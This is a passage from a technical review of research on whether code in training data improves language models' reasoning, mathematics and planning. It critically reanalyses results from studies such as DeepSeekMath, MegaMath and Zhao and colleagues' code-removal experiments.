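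In another test, the model turns active sentences into passive ones. It receives "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra", for instance, and has to write "her walrus above some zebra was admired by our vultures". The remaining tests come from BIG-bench. The table gives the percentage of correct answers according to the straight lines that Petty and colleagues fitted to their results:

| Task | Fixed budget, no code | Fixed budget, half code | Additive, no code | Additive, half code |
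|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences into logic (hard cases, simplified notation) | 19 | 26 | 16 | 24 |
| Active into passive | 89 | 69 | 78 | 64 |
| Five-digit arithmetic | 25 | 31 | 19 | 39 |
| Finding the meaning shared by related words | 36 | 32 | 35 | 32 |
| General knowledge | 25 | 20 | 24 | 19 |
| Implied meaning | 52 | 51 | 51 | 52 |

The two "no code" columns describe the same models. The columns differ because a straight line fits the results only roughly, so these numbers are approximate.

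Code clearly helped with the hard translations into logic. In the additive design, models trained on half code got about 24 per cent right, compared with about 15 per cent for models trained equally long on text alone. All the models already scored above 90 per cent on the easy cases. In the original, more complicated notation, scores on the hard cases stayed near zero with or without code.

Petty and colleagues conclude that code made the models better at working out who did what to whom, rather than at producing tidy formulas. Programs and logic both need matching brackets, but in most cases more code made little difference to how many of the models' formulas had balanced brackets. The benefit did not carry over to the passive sentences, where the answer is in English. Half-code models scored about 64 per cent there, while models trained equally long on text alone scored about 82. The text-only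 models had read twice as much text, which may explain part of the gap. But models that had read the same amount of text as the half-code models, and no code, scored about 78 per cent, so the added code itself seems to have done some harm.

The arithmetic gains are harder to interpret. Even on one-digit questions, the models without code got only about 38 per cent right. One five-digit question is 68824 times 42716, with seven answer choices, two of which are "banana" and "house". A model that ruled out the words and guessed among the numbers would be right 20 per cent of the time, and checking the last digit would improve its chances. Code may therefore have made the models better at recognising a plausible answer without teaching them to multiply. In the fixed-budget design, scores were highest at 40 to 50 per cent code and then tended to fall. The larger gain in the additive design may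 be partly due to longer training, which can't be ruled out because Petty and colleagues give no matching text-only scores for arithmetic.

They name four BIG-bench tasks that got worse with more code: the three language and knowledge tasks at the bottom of the table and a set of puzzles about imaginary worlds. The evidence for a decline in understanding implied meaning is very weak, because each question has two possible answers, the models scored barely above chance, and the fitted line rises slightly in the additive design. General knowledge, tested with questions such as how many legs horses have, fell by about five points in both designs when half the data was code. This loss is more convincing, although the models had very little general knowledge to begin with.

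### Does code help on average?

Petty and colleagues picked out those four tasks because their scores fell, but some tasks' scores would fall by chance alone. To test whether code affected the collection as a whole, they compared the slopes of all the fitted lines with the slopes from their shuffled data.

They did this with a permutation test. They first measured how the real slopes differed from the shuffled ones, for instance in their average. Then they pooled both sets, divided the pool at random into two groups, and measured the difference between those groups. They repeated this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the real one. For multiple-choice tasks in the fixed-budget design, the results were:

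| What they compared | p-value | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.0002 | Code changed scores on individual tasks by more than chance would |
| Upper quartile | 0.006 | The tasks that gained most gained more than chance would explain |
| Lower quartile | 0.74 | No sign that the tasks that lost most lost more than chance would explain |
| Mean | 0.10 | No clear effect on the average task |

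Code affects some tasks, and the evidence for gains is better than the evidence for losses. Petty and colleagues write in their discussion that code tends to raise BIG-bench scores "in aggregate", and they call the effect statistically significant. The result for the mean does not support this, because a difference in means at least this large would turn up about one time in ten if code had no effect. In their abstract, they say only that code helps with some kinds of task and can harm others.

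A non-significant mean does not prove that the average effect is zero. The effect may be too small for this test to detect, or gains and losses may cancel out. A developer deciding whether to leave out code would do better to look at the tasks their users care about. For example, losing some skill at writing logical formulas matters little in a translation tool but could matter a lot in a system that produces structured records.

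### Code when there is not enough text

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) asked whether code is good enough to replace text that a developer doesn't have. They trained models of 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens, replacing more of the English web text with Python in each successive mixture. They trained five models on each mixture and tested them on 19 language tasks.

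Muennighoff and colleagues found that code could replace up to half of a model's training text without lowering its average score. Beyond that, performance fell quickly. Scores on two tasks improved as soon as the training data contained any code: bAbI, which includes simple stories that require keeping track of people and objects, and WebNLG, which requires turning structured facts into sentences. They suggest that code may teach models to keep track of a changing situation over a long stretch of text.

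They conclude that adding code can double a developer's effective supply of training data. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the comparison does not include a model trained only on 42 billion tokens of text, so it is hard to say how much the Python contributed.

In the same experiments, models that read 21 billion tokens of text four times did about as well as models that read 84 billion different tokens once. A developer who is short of text can therefore repeat it up to about four times, instead of adding code, with little loss in performance. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend doing both, which stretches the supply eightfold. Leaving out code would then halve the amount of training that a given collection of text can support, which matters only to developers who have already used up their text.

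General web text also seems hard to replace. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a study of models with fewer than a billion parameters, removed one dataset at a time and measured how well the model then predicted samples of code, mathematics and general knowledge. Removing a collection of educational web pages worsened these predictions the most across the three.

### Do the findings hold for larger models?

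In their 2024 preprint, Aryabumi and colleagues wrote that their findings should hold for larger models because they had held from 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The published version leaves out this claim. The gains they describe at 2.8 billion parameters also come from comparing models that were all trained on code, so they don't show how much a larger model would lose if it were trained only on text.

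Such extrapolation calls for caution. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. Replacing general web pages with educational ones raised the smaller model's score by 5.0 points on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but lowered the larger model's score by 4.4. They also found that mixtures that improved one commonsense test often made another worse, so an average like Aryabumi and colleagues' depends heavily on which tests it includes. However, all nine mixtures contained code, so the experiment did not test what happens without it.

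Zhao and colleagues provide the best evidence at a larger scale. They removed pure code from a collection of about 10 trillion tokens and filled the gap with more of everything else. The models trained with pure code did worse than those trained without it on knowledge-intensive tasks, including difficult mathematics. They also did worse on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about the physical world, and on HellaSwag, one of the tests Aryabumi and colleagues use to support their claim that code improves reasoning.

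Zhao and colleagues think the disagreement comes partly from different definitions of code. They removed only standalone programs, already stripped of comments, and kept text mixed with code, such as notebooks and question-and-answer pages. Aryabumi and colleagues trained their text-only model without GitHub or StackExchange, which excluded many of the explanations along with the programs. If the explanations help with reasoning, rather than the programs themselves, both results make sense.

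This is plausible, but neither group tested it directly by removing the code-mixed text and keeping the programs. If true, it would also be a problem for anyone who wants a model that cannot program. Zhao and colleagues' models without pure code were still trained on a great deal of code, in pages that explain what it does, and those pages are also a good way to learn programming.

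## Effects of code data on mathematics

Small models seem to learn more mathematics from code than from ordinary web text, but less than from mathematical text. Replacing programs with mathematical text in the training data should therefore do little harm to a model's mathematical ability, and may improve it. No study has tested whether this holds when the developer also removes tutorials, notebooks and other pages that mix code with explanation.

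### Training on code before mathematics

The best evidence that code helps comes from Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, who worked at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They took a general model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained copies of it further on different data. One copy received 400 billion tokens of code and then 150 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. Another received 400 billion tokens of general text and then the same amount of mathematics. Two more copies were trained in a single stage, one on mathematics alone and one on code and mathematics mixed together. These are the percentages of problems each model solved, with the mathematics answered in words:

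| Further training | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| General text | 2.9 | 3.2 | 15.2 | 13.6 |
| General text, then mathematics | 19.1 | 14.4 | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Code | 5.9 | 3.6 | 25.0 | 40.0 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 | 17.0 |
| Mathematics only | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 29.3 | 39.4 |

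The fairest comparison is between the two models that trained on mathematics after 400 billion tokens of other data. The one that started with code scored 2.8 points higher on GSM8K, 0.9 on MATH, 2.5 on a set of Chinese school problems and 3.1 on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge. Each gap is small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so luck with the questions alone would typically produce a gap of about 1.5 points, and Shao and colleagues report no repeated runs. But the model that started with code led on all four tests, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Shao and colleagues conclude that code training improves reasoning, "at least for mathematical reasoning", and they built their main 7-billion-parameter model on a code model.

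Mathematical text had a much larger effect than code. Training on it alone raised the GSM8K score from 2.9 to 20.5, and training on 400 billion tokens of code first added only another 1.4 points. Shao and colleagues did not try replacing the code with another 400 billion tokens of mathematics. They had only 89 billion tokens of mathematics at that point, so they would have had to repeat them many times.

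When Shao and colleagues trained a model on a mix of code and mathematics, it did worse than a model trained on the same amount of mathematics alone. They suspect that a model this small can't absorb both at once. The mixed model did best only when the models could answer by writing a Python program, which uses coding skill directly.

The model trained on code and then mathematics also lost most of the programming skill it had gained from the code. Its HumanEval score fell from 25.0 back to its starting value of 12.2, and its MBPP score fell from 40.0 to 17.0. Yet it was the best of the seven models at mathematics. Whatever the code had contributed to its mathematics evidently survived this loss, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to separate mathematical ability from programming skill. But the original model could already write a little Python, so these results don't show how well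 a model that had never seen code would learn mathematics.

### Mixing code into mathematical text

*MegaMath* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides limited evidence on how the share of code in training data affects mathematics. The team trained a 1-billion-parameter model for a further 5 billion tokens on mathematical web pages, replacing different shares of the pages with programs that another model had selected for their mathematical content. The average score on mathematics problems answered in words was 19.0 with no code, 19.3 with one-eighth code, 19.5 with one-fifth, 16.4 with one-third and 17.5 with half. The small rise could easily be chance. The fall is larger, although the partial recovery at half code suggests that scores vary by a point or so from run to run.

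Models did much better when trained on text that combined code with explanation than when trained on ordinary programs. Zhou and colleagues had a language model turn web documents into short blocks, each with a title, a mathematical expression, its result and code to calculate it. They ran the code and kept only the blocks whose code gave the expected output. When these blocks replaced ordinary programs as one-eighth of the training data, the average score rose from 18.8 to 22.5. A model trained on the blocks alone scored 30.8.

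The code may not be the reason, since the blocks also contain mathematics newly written by a much stronger model. *MathCoder2* (2024) comes closer to separating the effect of the code from that of the written mathematics. Its experiments compare adding only the worded reasoning steps, only the matching code, and both joined. The joined version worked best, which suggests that code can add something to a good explanation, although that version also gives the model more text about each problem.

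### Removing standalone programs from a large collection

Zhao and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against the idea that code helps. Their 10-trillion-token collection has seven domains: web pages, pure code, code mixed with natural language, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text. They replaced the pure code with more data from the other six. The pure code came mainly from GitHub, and they counted a file only if it was more than 60 per cent code after comments and boilerplate were removed.

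Their main models are mixture-of-experts models. In an ordinary ("dense") model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and a component called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The layer's output is

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + Eₛ(x)

where x is the layer's internal representation of the token, the E's are the chosen experts' outputs, and the g's are weights set by the router. Eₛ is a shared expert that processes every token. A developer can thus give a model a great many parameters without using them all at every step. The names can mislead, because nobody assigns an expert to a subject. Any specialisation develops during training.

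The main model trained with pure code scored on average 14.38 per cent lower in mathematics than the one trained without it. Its score on GSM8K was about the same (0.4 per cent higher), but on harder tests it scored 22.64 per cent lower on MATH, 47.16 per cent lower on OlympiadBench and 71.53 per cent lower on Minerva-Math. Zhao and colleagues conclude that code competes with mathematics, especially difficult mathematics.

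All of these are relative changes. Zhao and colleagues show the main model's scores only in a chart, but they list exact scores for four other models that they trained to check the result. In this table, the score with pure code comes first and the score without it second:

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Average of listed mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 experts | 54.6 / 56.5 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 | 33.8 / 35.9 |
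| 16 experts | 46.4 / 49.7 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 | 30.4 / 31.3 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 64.6 / 63.1 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 | 42.5 / 43.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 27.0 / 29.6 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 | 24.1 / 25.4 |

The averages here are recalculated from the seven or eight scores listed for each model. The paper's own averages cover a few more tests, and one looks like a misprint. The mathematics average listed for the smallest model with code, 20.08, is exactly the average of its programming scores.

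On these figures, including pure code lowers mathematics scores by one or two points, or 3 to 6 per cent. The loss on MATH-500, a sample of 500 problems from MATH, is the most convincing result because it appears in all four models, at 3 to 7 points. The 32-expert model lost 7.2 points, a relative loss of 21 per cent, so the main model's 22.64 per cent probably also means a loss of several points.

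On OlympiadBench, all four of these models did better with code, whereas the main model did worse. Judging by the scores, the test has 675 problems, of which the smallest model solved 28 with code and four without. That is a sevenfold increase, but a gain of only 3.6 percentage points. Minerva-Math seems to have 272 problems, so the 32-expert model's relative loss of 27 per cent on it amounts to ten problems. Zhao and colleagues describe the results for the four extra models as consistent with their main findings. This is true of the average and of MATH, but the claim that code does more harm as problems get harder has much less support.

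The models also trained on less data than the size of the collection suggests. According to the training details, training ran for 24,000 steps with 2,048 stretches of text in each. Zhao and colleagues do not give the length of a stretch. If it was 4,096 tokens, a common choice, each model trained on about 200 billion tokens, or 2 per cent of the 10 trillion in the collection. Each stretch would have to be about 200,000 tokens long to cover the whole collection.

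Finally, the models without pure code were trained on more mathematics. If pure code made up a fifth of the original mixture, removing it would have increased every other domain by a quarter. When Zhao and colleagues removed mathematical text from the 32-expert model's data, GSM8K fell from 54.6 to 25.3 and MATH-500 from 26.4 to 7.0, so the extra mathematics could easily account for a gain of one or two points. Code may therefore harm mathematical ability only by taking up room in the training data. Adding code while keeping the amount of mathematics the same would test this.

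### Derivations laid out like code

Zhao and colleagues suspected that the useful part of code-like text is its structure, with each step set out explicitly and in order. To find mathematics with the same structure, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish 200,000 pieces of code from 200,000 pieces of ordinary text. They ran it on their mathematical data and selected the passages it classified as code, which they call "cognitive scaffolds". They checked a sample of these passages and found no leftover programs.

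One of their examples asks for every whole number n such that n² + n + 1 divides n⁵ + n² + 1. The solution, under numbered headings, goes roughly like this:

1. Call the divisor d. Since n³ − 1 = (n − 1)d, dividing n³ by d leaves the same remainder as dividing 1 by d.
2. So n⁵, which is n² × n³, can be replaced by n², and the question becomes whether d divides 2n² + 1.
3. Subtracting 2d from 2n² + 1 leaves −2n − 1, so d must divide 2n + 1.
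4. As n grows, d soon becomes larger than 2n + 1, which leaves only a few values to check. The answers are −2, −1, 0 and 1.

Each line here depends on an earlier one in a way that is easy to follow, although none of it is programming. The selected passages were about five times as long as the original mathematical text and had 4.4 steps on average instead of 3.4. Much more of their text was indented.

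Zhao and colleagues replaced some of the ordinary mathematics data with these passages and kept the total amount of mathematics data the same. Average mathematics scores rose by 17.56 per cent, with gains of 23.17 per cent on MATH and 47.78 per cent on OlympiadBench. Scores fell by 6.29 per cent on GSM8K, where a short answer in plain words is often enough. Programming scores fell by only about 1 per cent.

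These are again relative changes, and the OlympiadBench figure deserves little weight given the reversals in the other models. The cause is also uncertain. Longer and more thorough solutions might help whether or not they look like code, and Zhao and colleagues did not compare their passages with equally long solutions in ordinary prose. They also tried only one replacement ratio. Still, if the result is right, a developer can improve a model's mathematics without any programs by choosing better mathematical text.

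### Which experts were active

Because their models used a mixture-of-experts design, Zhao and colleagues could also record how often the router chose each of 64 experts while a model worked on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. They compared these frequencies across models trained on different data, which provides evidence on whether coding and mathematics share a mechanism.

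They measured the difference between two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the shares of work going to each expert in the two models, and M is the average of P and Q, then

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) adds up P × log₂(P/M) over all the experts. The result is 0 if the two models divide the work identically and 1 if they have no experts in common. With only two experts, a model that splits its work 70:30 and one that splits it 30:70 have a divergence of about 0.12.

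Removing pure code greatly changed which experts were active during programming. It also changed some of the routing during mathematics. Zhao and colleagues take this second change as a sign that the two domains are linked inside the model. Removing the structured derivations changed the routing much less.

This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Expert 7 in one model may not have the same function as expert 7 in another trained separately. The small changes in the model without structured derivations suggest that the numbering stayed roughly aligned, but Zhao and colleagues would need a second run on the full data to show how much routing varies by chance. They also only observed which experts were active. To test whether mathematics depends on the experts used for programming, they would need to switch those experts off and measure whether mathematics scores fell.

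### Does mathematics help with programming?

A developer who replaced code with mathematics to keep a model from learning to program would partly fail if mathematics also taught programming. Zhao and colleagues tested whether it does by removing the mathematics from the training data and keeping the code. With mathematics, their main model did 37.11 per cent better on CodeForces and 11.26 per cent better on LiveCodeBench, both tests of contest programming. It did 6.12 per cent worse on MBPP and 17.30 per cent worse on CruxEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a given program does. They suggest that mathematics teaches problem-solving skills useful in contests but interferes with tasks that mix several kinds of reasoning.

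The other four models do not show this pattern. All four did better on CruxEval with mathematics in their training data, by 1 to 5 points. On CodeForces, the 32-expert model scored 5.6 with mathematics and 3.9 without, but the 5-billion-parameter model scored 1.2 with it and 5.9 without. The remaining two scored 1.17 regardless of their training data. Differences this small and inconsistent are very weak evidence on whether mathematics helps with contest programming.

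In Shao and colleagues' experiment, training on 150 billion tokens of mathematics alone barely changed the model's programming scores. Its HumanEval score went from 12.2 to 11.6 and its MBPP score from 13.0 to 13.2.

In *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026) skipped pretraining and trained models from random parameters, using only worked solutions to mathematics problems. The models, which came in four sizes from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, solved between 74 and 80 per cent of MATH-500 but performed poorly on programming. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on solutions to programming problems solved 51 per cent of one version of LiveCodeBench but performed poorly on mathematics.

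So a model can become very good at competition mathematics without learning to program. This doesn't show that a generally capable model can do without code, because these models are specialists trained almost entirely on worked solutions. Those solutions came from other language models, which had probably been trained on code. Hassid and colleagues also found that fully pretrained models did poorly outside their own subject after the same single-subject training, so such training may suppress skills that a model already has.

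Training on mathematics has improved programming mainly in models that could already program. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone also improved two existing models' scores on LiveCodeBench. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) repeats the finding with stronger starting models. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026), models learn to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics made them better at picking good programs, while training on programs helped little with mathematics. One reason may be that a program can pass its tests and still contain a bug, so training on programs sometimes rewards the wrong choice.

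The effect is not universal. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves puzzle-solving but often makes coding worse. In all of these studies, the models had already learned to program before this training. At that stage, practice in mathematics may strengthen problem-solving habits that programming also uses. This would fit the K2 Team's experience that a model trained in mathematics was a better starting point for building a specialized coding model.

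*Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) gives a much larger estimate. It fits a statistical model to the training mixtures and benchmark scores of existing models to estimate how much each kind of data contributes to a test beyond the effect of adding tokens. For HumanEval, the coefficient is 1.34 for mathematics and 0.47 for code. Taken literally, this means that mathematical text improves Python programming more than code does, which is very hard to believe because in Shao and colleagues' experiment code doubled the HumanEval score and mathematics did not raise it. More likely, developers who train on a lot of mathematics also do other things that improve coding.

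### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree about the effect of code mostly because the code replaced different kinds of data. In Shao and colleagues' two-stage experiment, code replaced general text, and mathematics improved. In Petty and colleagues' experiment, it replaced general web pages, and tiny models got better at multiple-choice arithmetic. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, it replaced mathematical pages; small amounts made no clear difference, and larger amounts did harm. Zhao and colleagues replaced some of every kind of data, including mathematics, with code, and scores fell slightly. These results make sense if a page of code is better training data for mathematics than an average web page but worse than a page of mathematics.

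The order of training also matters. Shao and colleagues found that code helped when it came before the mathematics but hurt when the two were mixed in the same amounts. Zhao and colleagues included code throughout training. A developer who wants the benefit of code with the least harm would probably train on it early and finish on mathematics.

The difficulty of the tests explains less than Zhao and colleagues suggest. Shao and colleagues' code-first model did better on both easy and hard problems. In Zhao and colleagues' four extra models, code had mixed effects on GSM8K, the easiest of three tests, lowered scores on MATH-500, and raised them on OlympiadBench, the hardest.

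The definition of code probably matters as well. Shao and colleagues describe their data only as code tokens, and ordinary program files contain many comments in English. Zhao and colleagues removed such comments from their data. Some of the benefit that Shao and colleagues found may come from the comments.

### What remains after removing pure code

Zhao and colleagues' models trained without pure code could still program, because their training data kept the code-mixed text and included extra to help fill the gap. The 5-billion-parameter model solved 25.0 per cent of HumanEval without pure code and 48.8 per cent with it. The 32-expert model solved 17.7 per cent without it and 47.0 per cent with it. Only the smallest model came close to losing the skill, falling from 24.4 per cent to 2.4. A developer who wants a model that cannot program would also have to remove much of the code-mixed text,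 and Zhao and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure how that would affect the model's other abilities.

Removing all code could harm mathematical ability more than removing only pure code. In both *MegaMath* and *MathCoder2*, the code that helped most with mathematics came with an explanation. Measuring this effect would require training three models on the same amount of mathematics: one with all the code, one without pure code, and one without any code.

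## Effects on planning, and what could replace code in the training data

Very little direct evidence shows whether code data improves planning. The best evidence is about keeping track of how things change, a skill that planning relies on. Models given a lot of extra training on code are often better at this, although two of the smaller ones gained little. Researchers have also tried several kinds of training data that might replace code, but most of them either contain code or make code easier to learn.

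### Keeping track of what changes

Planning requires keeping track of what each step changes, as a cook planning a meal has to know what will be in the bowl after each step. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024) tested this skill in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*. The model reads what each of seven boxes contains, then reads up to twelve changes, and has to work out the final contents.

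One of their examples has six changes. Somebody takes the car out of Box 0, takes the paper and string out of Box 3, puts a plane into Box 0, moves the map from Box 6 to Box 2, takes the bill out of Box 4, and puts a coat into Box 3. Sorted by box, the solution is:

| Box | At the start | What happens to it | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | car | car out, plane in | plane |
| 1 | cross | nothing | cross |
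| 2 | bag, machine | map in | bag, machine, map |
| 3 | paper, string | both out, coat in | coat |
| 4 | bill | bill out | empty |
| 5 | apple, cash, glass | nothing | apple, cash, glass |
| 6 | bottle, map | map out | bottle |

A model can get Boxes 1 and 5 right by copying the first description, but to get Box 3 right it has to account for two changes several sentences apart. Kim and colleagues therefore reported scores separately by how many changes affected a box. They also compared the models with a program that guesses up to three objects at random from those mentioned together with the box.

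Kim and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with an ordinary model and a version trained further on code. In three pairs (Llama 2 with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek with 7 billion), the code version did consistently better on boxes whose contents had changed. The gains were small in the other two pairs, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Gemma. Both 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models did no better than random guessing on any of the changed boxes, and both Gemma models did no better than that after more than two changes. The paper concludes that code brings consistent improvements across model families and sizes, which is a little stronger than these results support.

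Model size and the amount of code may both matter. DeepSeek's code version is as small as the Llama model that barely improved, but its extra training used 2 trillion tokens, four times as many as Code Llama's.

The code versions also had more training overall, and Kim and colleagues had no models trained equally long on extra text. Their experiments with mathematics are a partial check on whether any further training improves tracking. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama was right for 45.5 per cent of the boxes that had changed, and a version trained further on mathematics was right for 47.9 per cent. Three other models also gained little or nothing from mathematics. If any further training helped, these models should have gained more. But the mathematical training was much shorter than the code training, and two of the four models had already had the code training, so the experiments don't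 show that mathematics is a poor way to learn this skill.

With total training held constant, Muennighoff and colleagues also found that code helped with stories about people and objects moving around. Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that code improves tracking. They do not show how good a large model could become at it without code.

### Plans written in the form of code

Wen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models by Scaling Code-form Planning*, trained three models to write a plan before answering. For the training data, they took 2 million questions and answers from the web and had another model outline the logic of each answer in Python-style pseudocode, with loops for repeated steps and "if" statements for choices. The pseudocode did not have to run. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions and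 answers without the outlines.

The outlines raised scores on 13 reasoning tests by a relative average of 25.1 per cent. They helped more when a question needed more steps. On questions that require combining facts from several passages, the relative gain was 6.3 per cent with two facts and 43.8 per cent with four. This fits Fu and colleagues' original idea that code is most useful on long problems.

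Only one of the 13 tests, ALFWorld, measures planning in the sense of choosing actions. The model has to complete chores in a simulated household, reading a description of what happened after each action. These are the percentages of chores completed:

| Model | Before this training | Trained on answers only | Trained on outlines and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23.2 | 14.1 | 23.2 |
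| Llama 2 7B | 6.1 | 12.1 | 14.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 23.2 | 21.2 | 33.3 |

Wen and colleagues report a relative gain of 64.5 per cent for Mistral, but the outlines only brought the model back to its original score. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/99, which suggests about a hundred chores. With so few, luck alone would typically produce a gap of five or six points between two equally good models. Only the largest model's 12-point gain is both well above this and an improvement on the original model.

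Wen and colleagues also tried outlines in ordinary English. These helped too, but code-form outlines scored 23.2 on ALFWorld's household chores, about five points (27.5 per cent) higher than the English ones.

To find out why, they measured how hard each text was for the model to predict, where a lower number means easier:

| Form of the outline | Predicting the outline | Predicting the answer, given the outline |
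|---|---|---|
| English | 0.351 | 0.337 |
| Code | 0.237 | 0.347 |

The model predicted the answer slightly better from an outline in English than from one in code. Code's advantage was that the outline was easier for the model to write. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because code is more concise and because pretraining data contains far more code than written-out plans. If the second reason is the main one, a model trained without any code might do as well, or better, with plans in English.

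This experiment is therefore weak evidence on whether planning depends on code data. It shows that models that already know code can use it to organise an answer. To measure what code data contributes to planning, researchers would have to pretrain models with and without code and test both on tasks like ALFWorld. None of the controlled pretraining experiments by Aryabumi, Petty, Muennighoff, Zhao and their colleagues did this. Claims that a model needs code to plan, or that it doesn't, are mostly based on extrapolation from the results on tracking.

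### Which features of code help

If code helps because of some feature, such as its strict layout, a developer might find that feature in other text. In *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for such a feature by damaging code in different ways and training models on the damaged code.

They started with 120,000 programming problems, with solutions spread evenly over ten programming languages. They altered the solutions in 13 ways, which they divided into changes of structure and changes of meaning. For example, the line `for char in text:`, which starts a loop over the characters in a piece of text, might change like this:

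| Alteration | Their category | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all spaces and line breaks | Structure | `forcharintext:` |
| Turn it into pseudocode | Structure | `FOR EACH character` |
| Rewrite it as steps in English | Structure | "Go through the characters one at a time." |
| Rename the variables | Meaning | `for var_1 in var_2:` |
| Swap keywords for nonsense words | Meaning | `foo char quux text:` |
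| Add misleading comments | Meaning | The same line, with a comment about astrology |

The other alterations included flowcharts, an invented programming language, and comments shuffled between programs. Waheed and colleagues ran 3,331 experiments, fine-tuning models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters from five families. They tested the models on everyday reasoning and general knowledge, mathematics, and code.

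Nearly every alteration lowered scores compared with intact code. Changing the code's structure lowered them more than changing its meaning, especially in mathematics and code, and the difference was clearer in larger models. Outside code generation, though, pseudocode and flowcharts often matched or beat real code with far fewer tokens. Steps written in English generally did worst. Programs with misleading comments or nonsense keywords often did surprisingly well.

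The conclusion that structure matters most depends on how Waheed and colleagues sorted the alterations. They count pseudocode and flowcharts as damage to structure, but these did little harm, so most of the loss must come from the other three alterations in that group: missing spaces, the invented language, and English steps. They class nonsense keywords as a change of meaning, even though these also stop a program from running. A more cautious reading is that models benefit from seeing a procedure's steps laid out clearly, and that the exact notation matters much less.

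Even intact code helps only modestly outside mathematics and programming. Waheed and colleagues compared four versions of each of 14 models: one with no fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on code, one on ordinary English instructions, and one on an even mix of the two. One of the two versions with code came first on 64 per cent of the everyday reasoning and knowledge tests, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In mathematics, the figure was 86 per cent, which is much stronger evidence that code helps.

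These models had presumably learned a great deal of code in pretraining, and 120,000 examples may change such a model only slightly, whatever they contain. That could be why damaged code did so well and why English steps, which make less use of what the model already knows, did badly. A model pretrained without code might respond differently.

The results are still discouraging for a developer who wants the benefits of code without the programming skill. Pseudocode worked well, but a model that can write good pseudocode has most of what it needs to program. Steps written in English would teach the least programming notation, but they worked worst. The code-like mathematical derivations that Zhao and colleagues selected may be a better compromise, because they are clearly laid out but contain no programs.

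The choice of programming language made little difference overall. Models trained on Python often did best on tests in ordinary English, while those trained on Java or Rust were often among the best at mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest that Python helps because it looks more like English, and that Rust and similar languages help because they spell out more detail.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

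Another way to find out what code contributes is to identify which training documents made a trained model's answers more likely. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024).

They used influence functions, which estimate how much more or less probable an answer would have become if a given document had counted slightly more in training. The estimate comes from comparing how the document and the answer would each change the model's parameters, so it doesn't require retraining the model without the document.

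Ruis and colleagues ranked 5 million pretraining documents in this way for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics problems, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving an equation for x.

For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55 per cent of the time for the smaller model and 30 per cent for the larger. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4 per cent and zero. The most influential documents for a reasoning question tended to show how to solve that kind of problem. For questions about slopes, they included 13 documents that gave the formula, (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁), and 7 that calculated a slope in code.

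StackExchange documents appeared among the most influential about ten times as often as expected by chance, and other code about twice as often. The pattern was much the same at the bottom of the ranking, among documents that made the model's answer less likely. Code therefore strongly affects these answers in both directions, but the ranking doesn't show whether its overall effect is good or bad. Ruis and colleagues don't settle which kinds of code help and which harm.

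Documents that influenced answers to one slope question also tended to influence answers to other slope questions, but mostly not answers to other types of question. This suggests that a model learns many separate procedures, each from documents that demonstrate it, rather than one general habit of reasoning from code. If so, a developer could replace much of the code with other demonstrations of the same procedures, since a page of algebra shows how to calculate a slope just as well as a JavaScript function does. But the evidence covers only very simple mathematics and a sample of the training data, so it may not apply to planning.

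### Predicting what a program does, in words

In *CodeI/O*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the reasoning in programs from the programming. They turned a large collection of code into exercises in which the model works out what a function will return for a given input, or finds an input that would produce a given output, and explains its reasoning in ordinary language.

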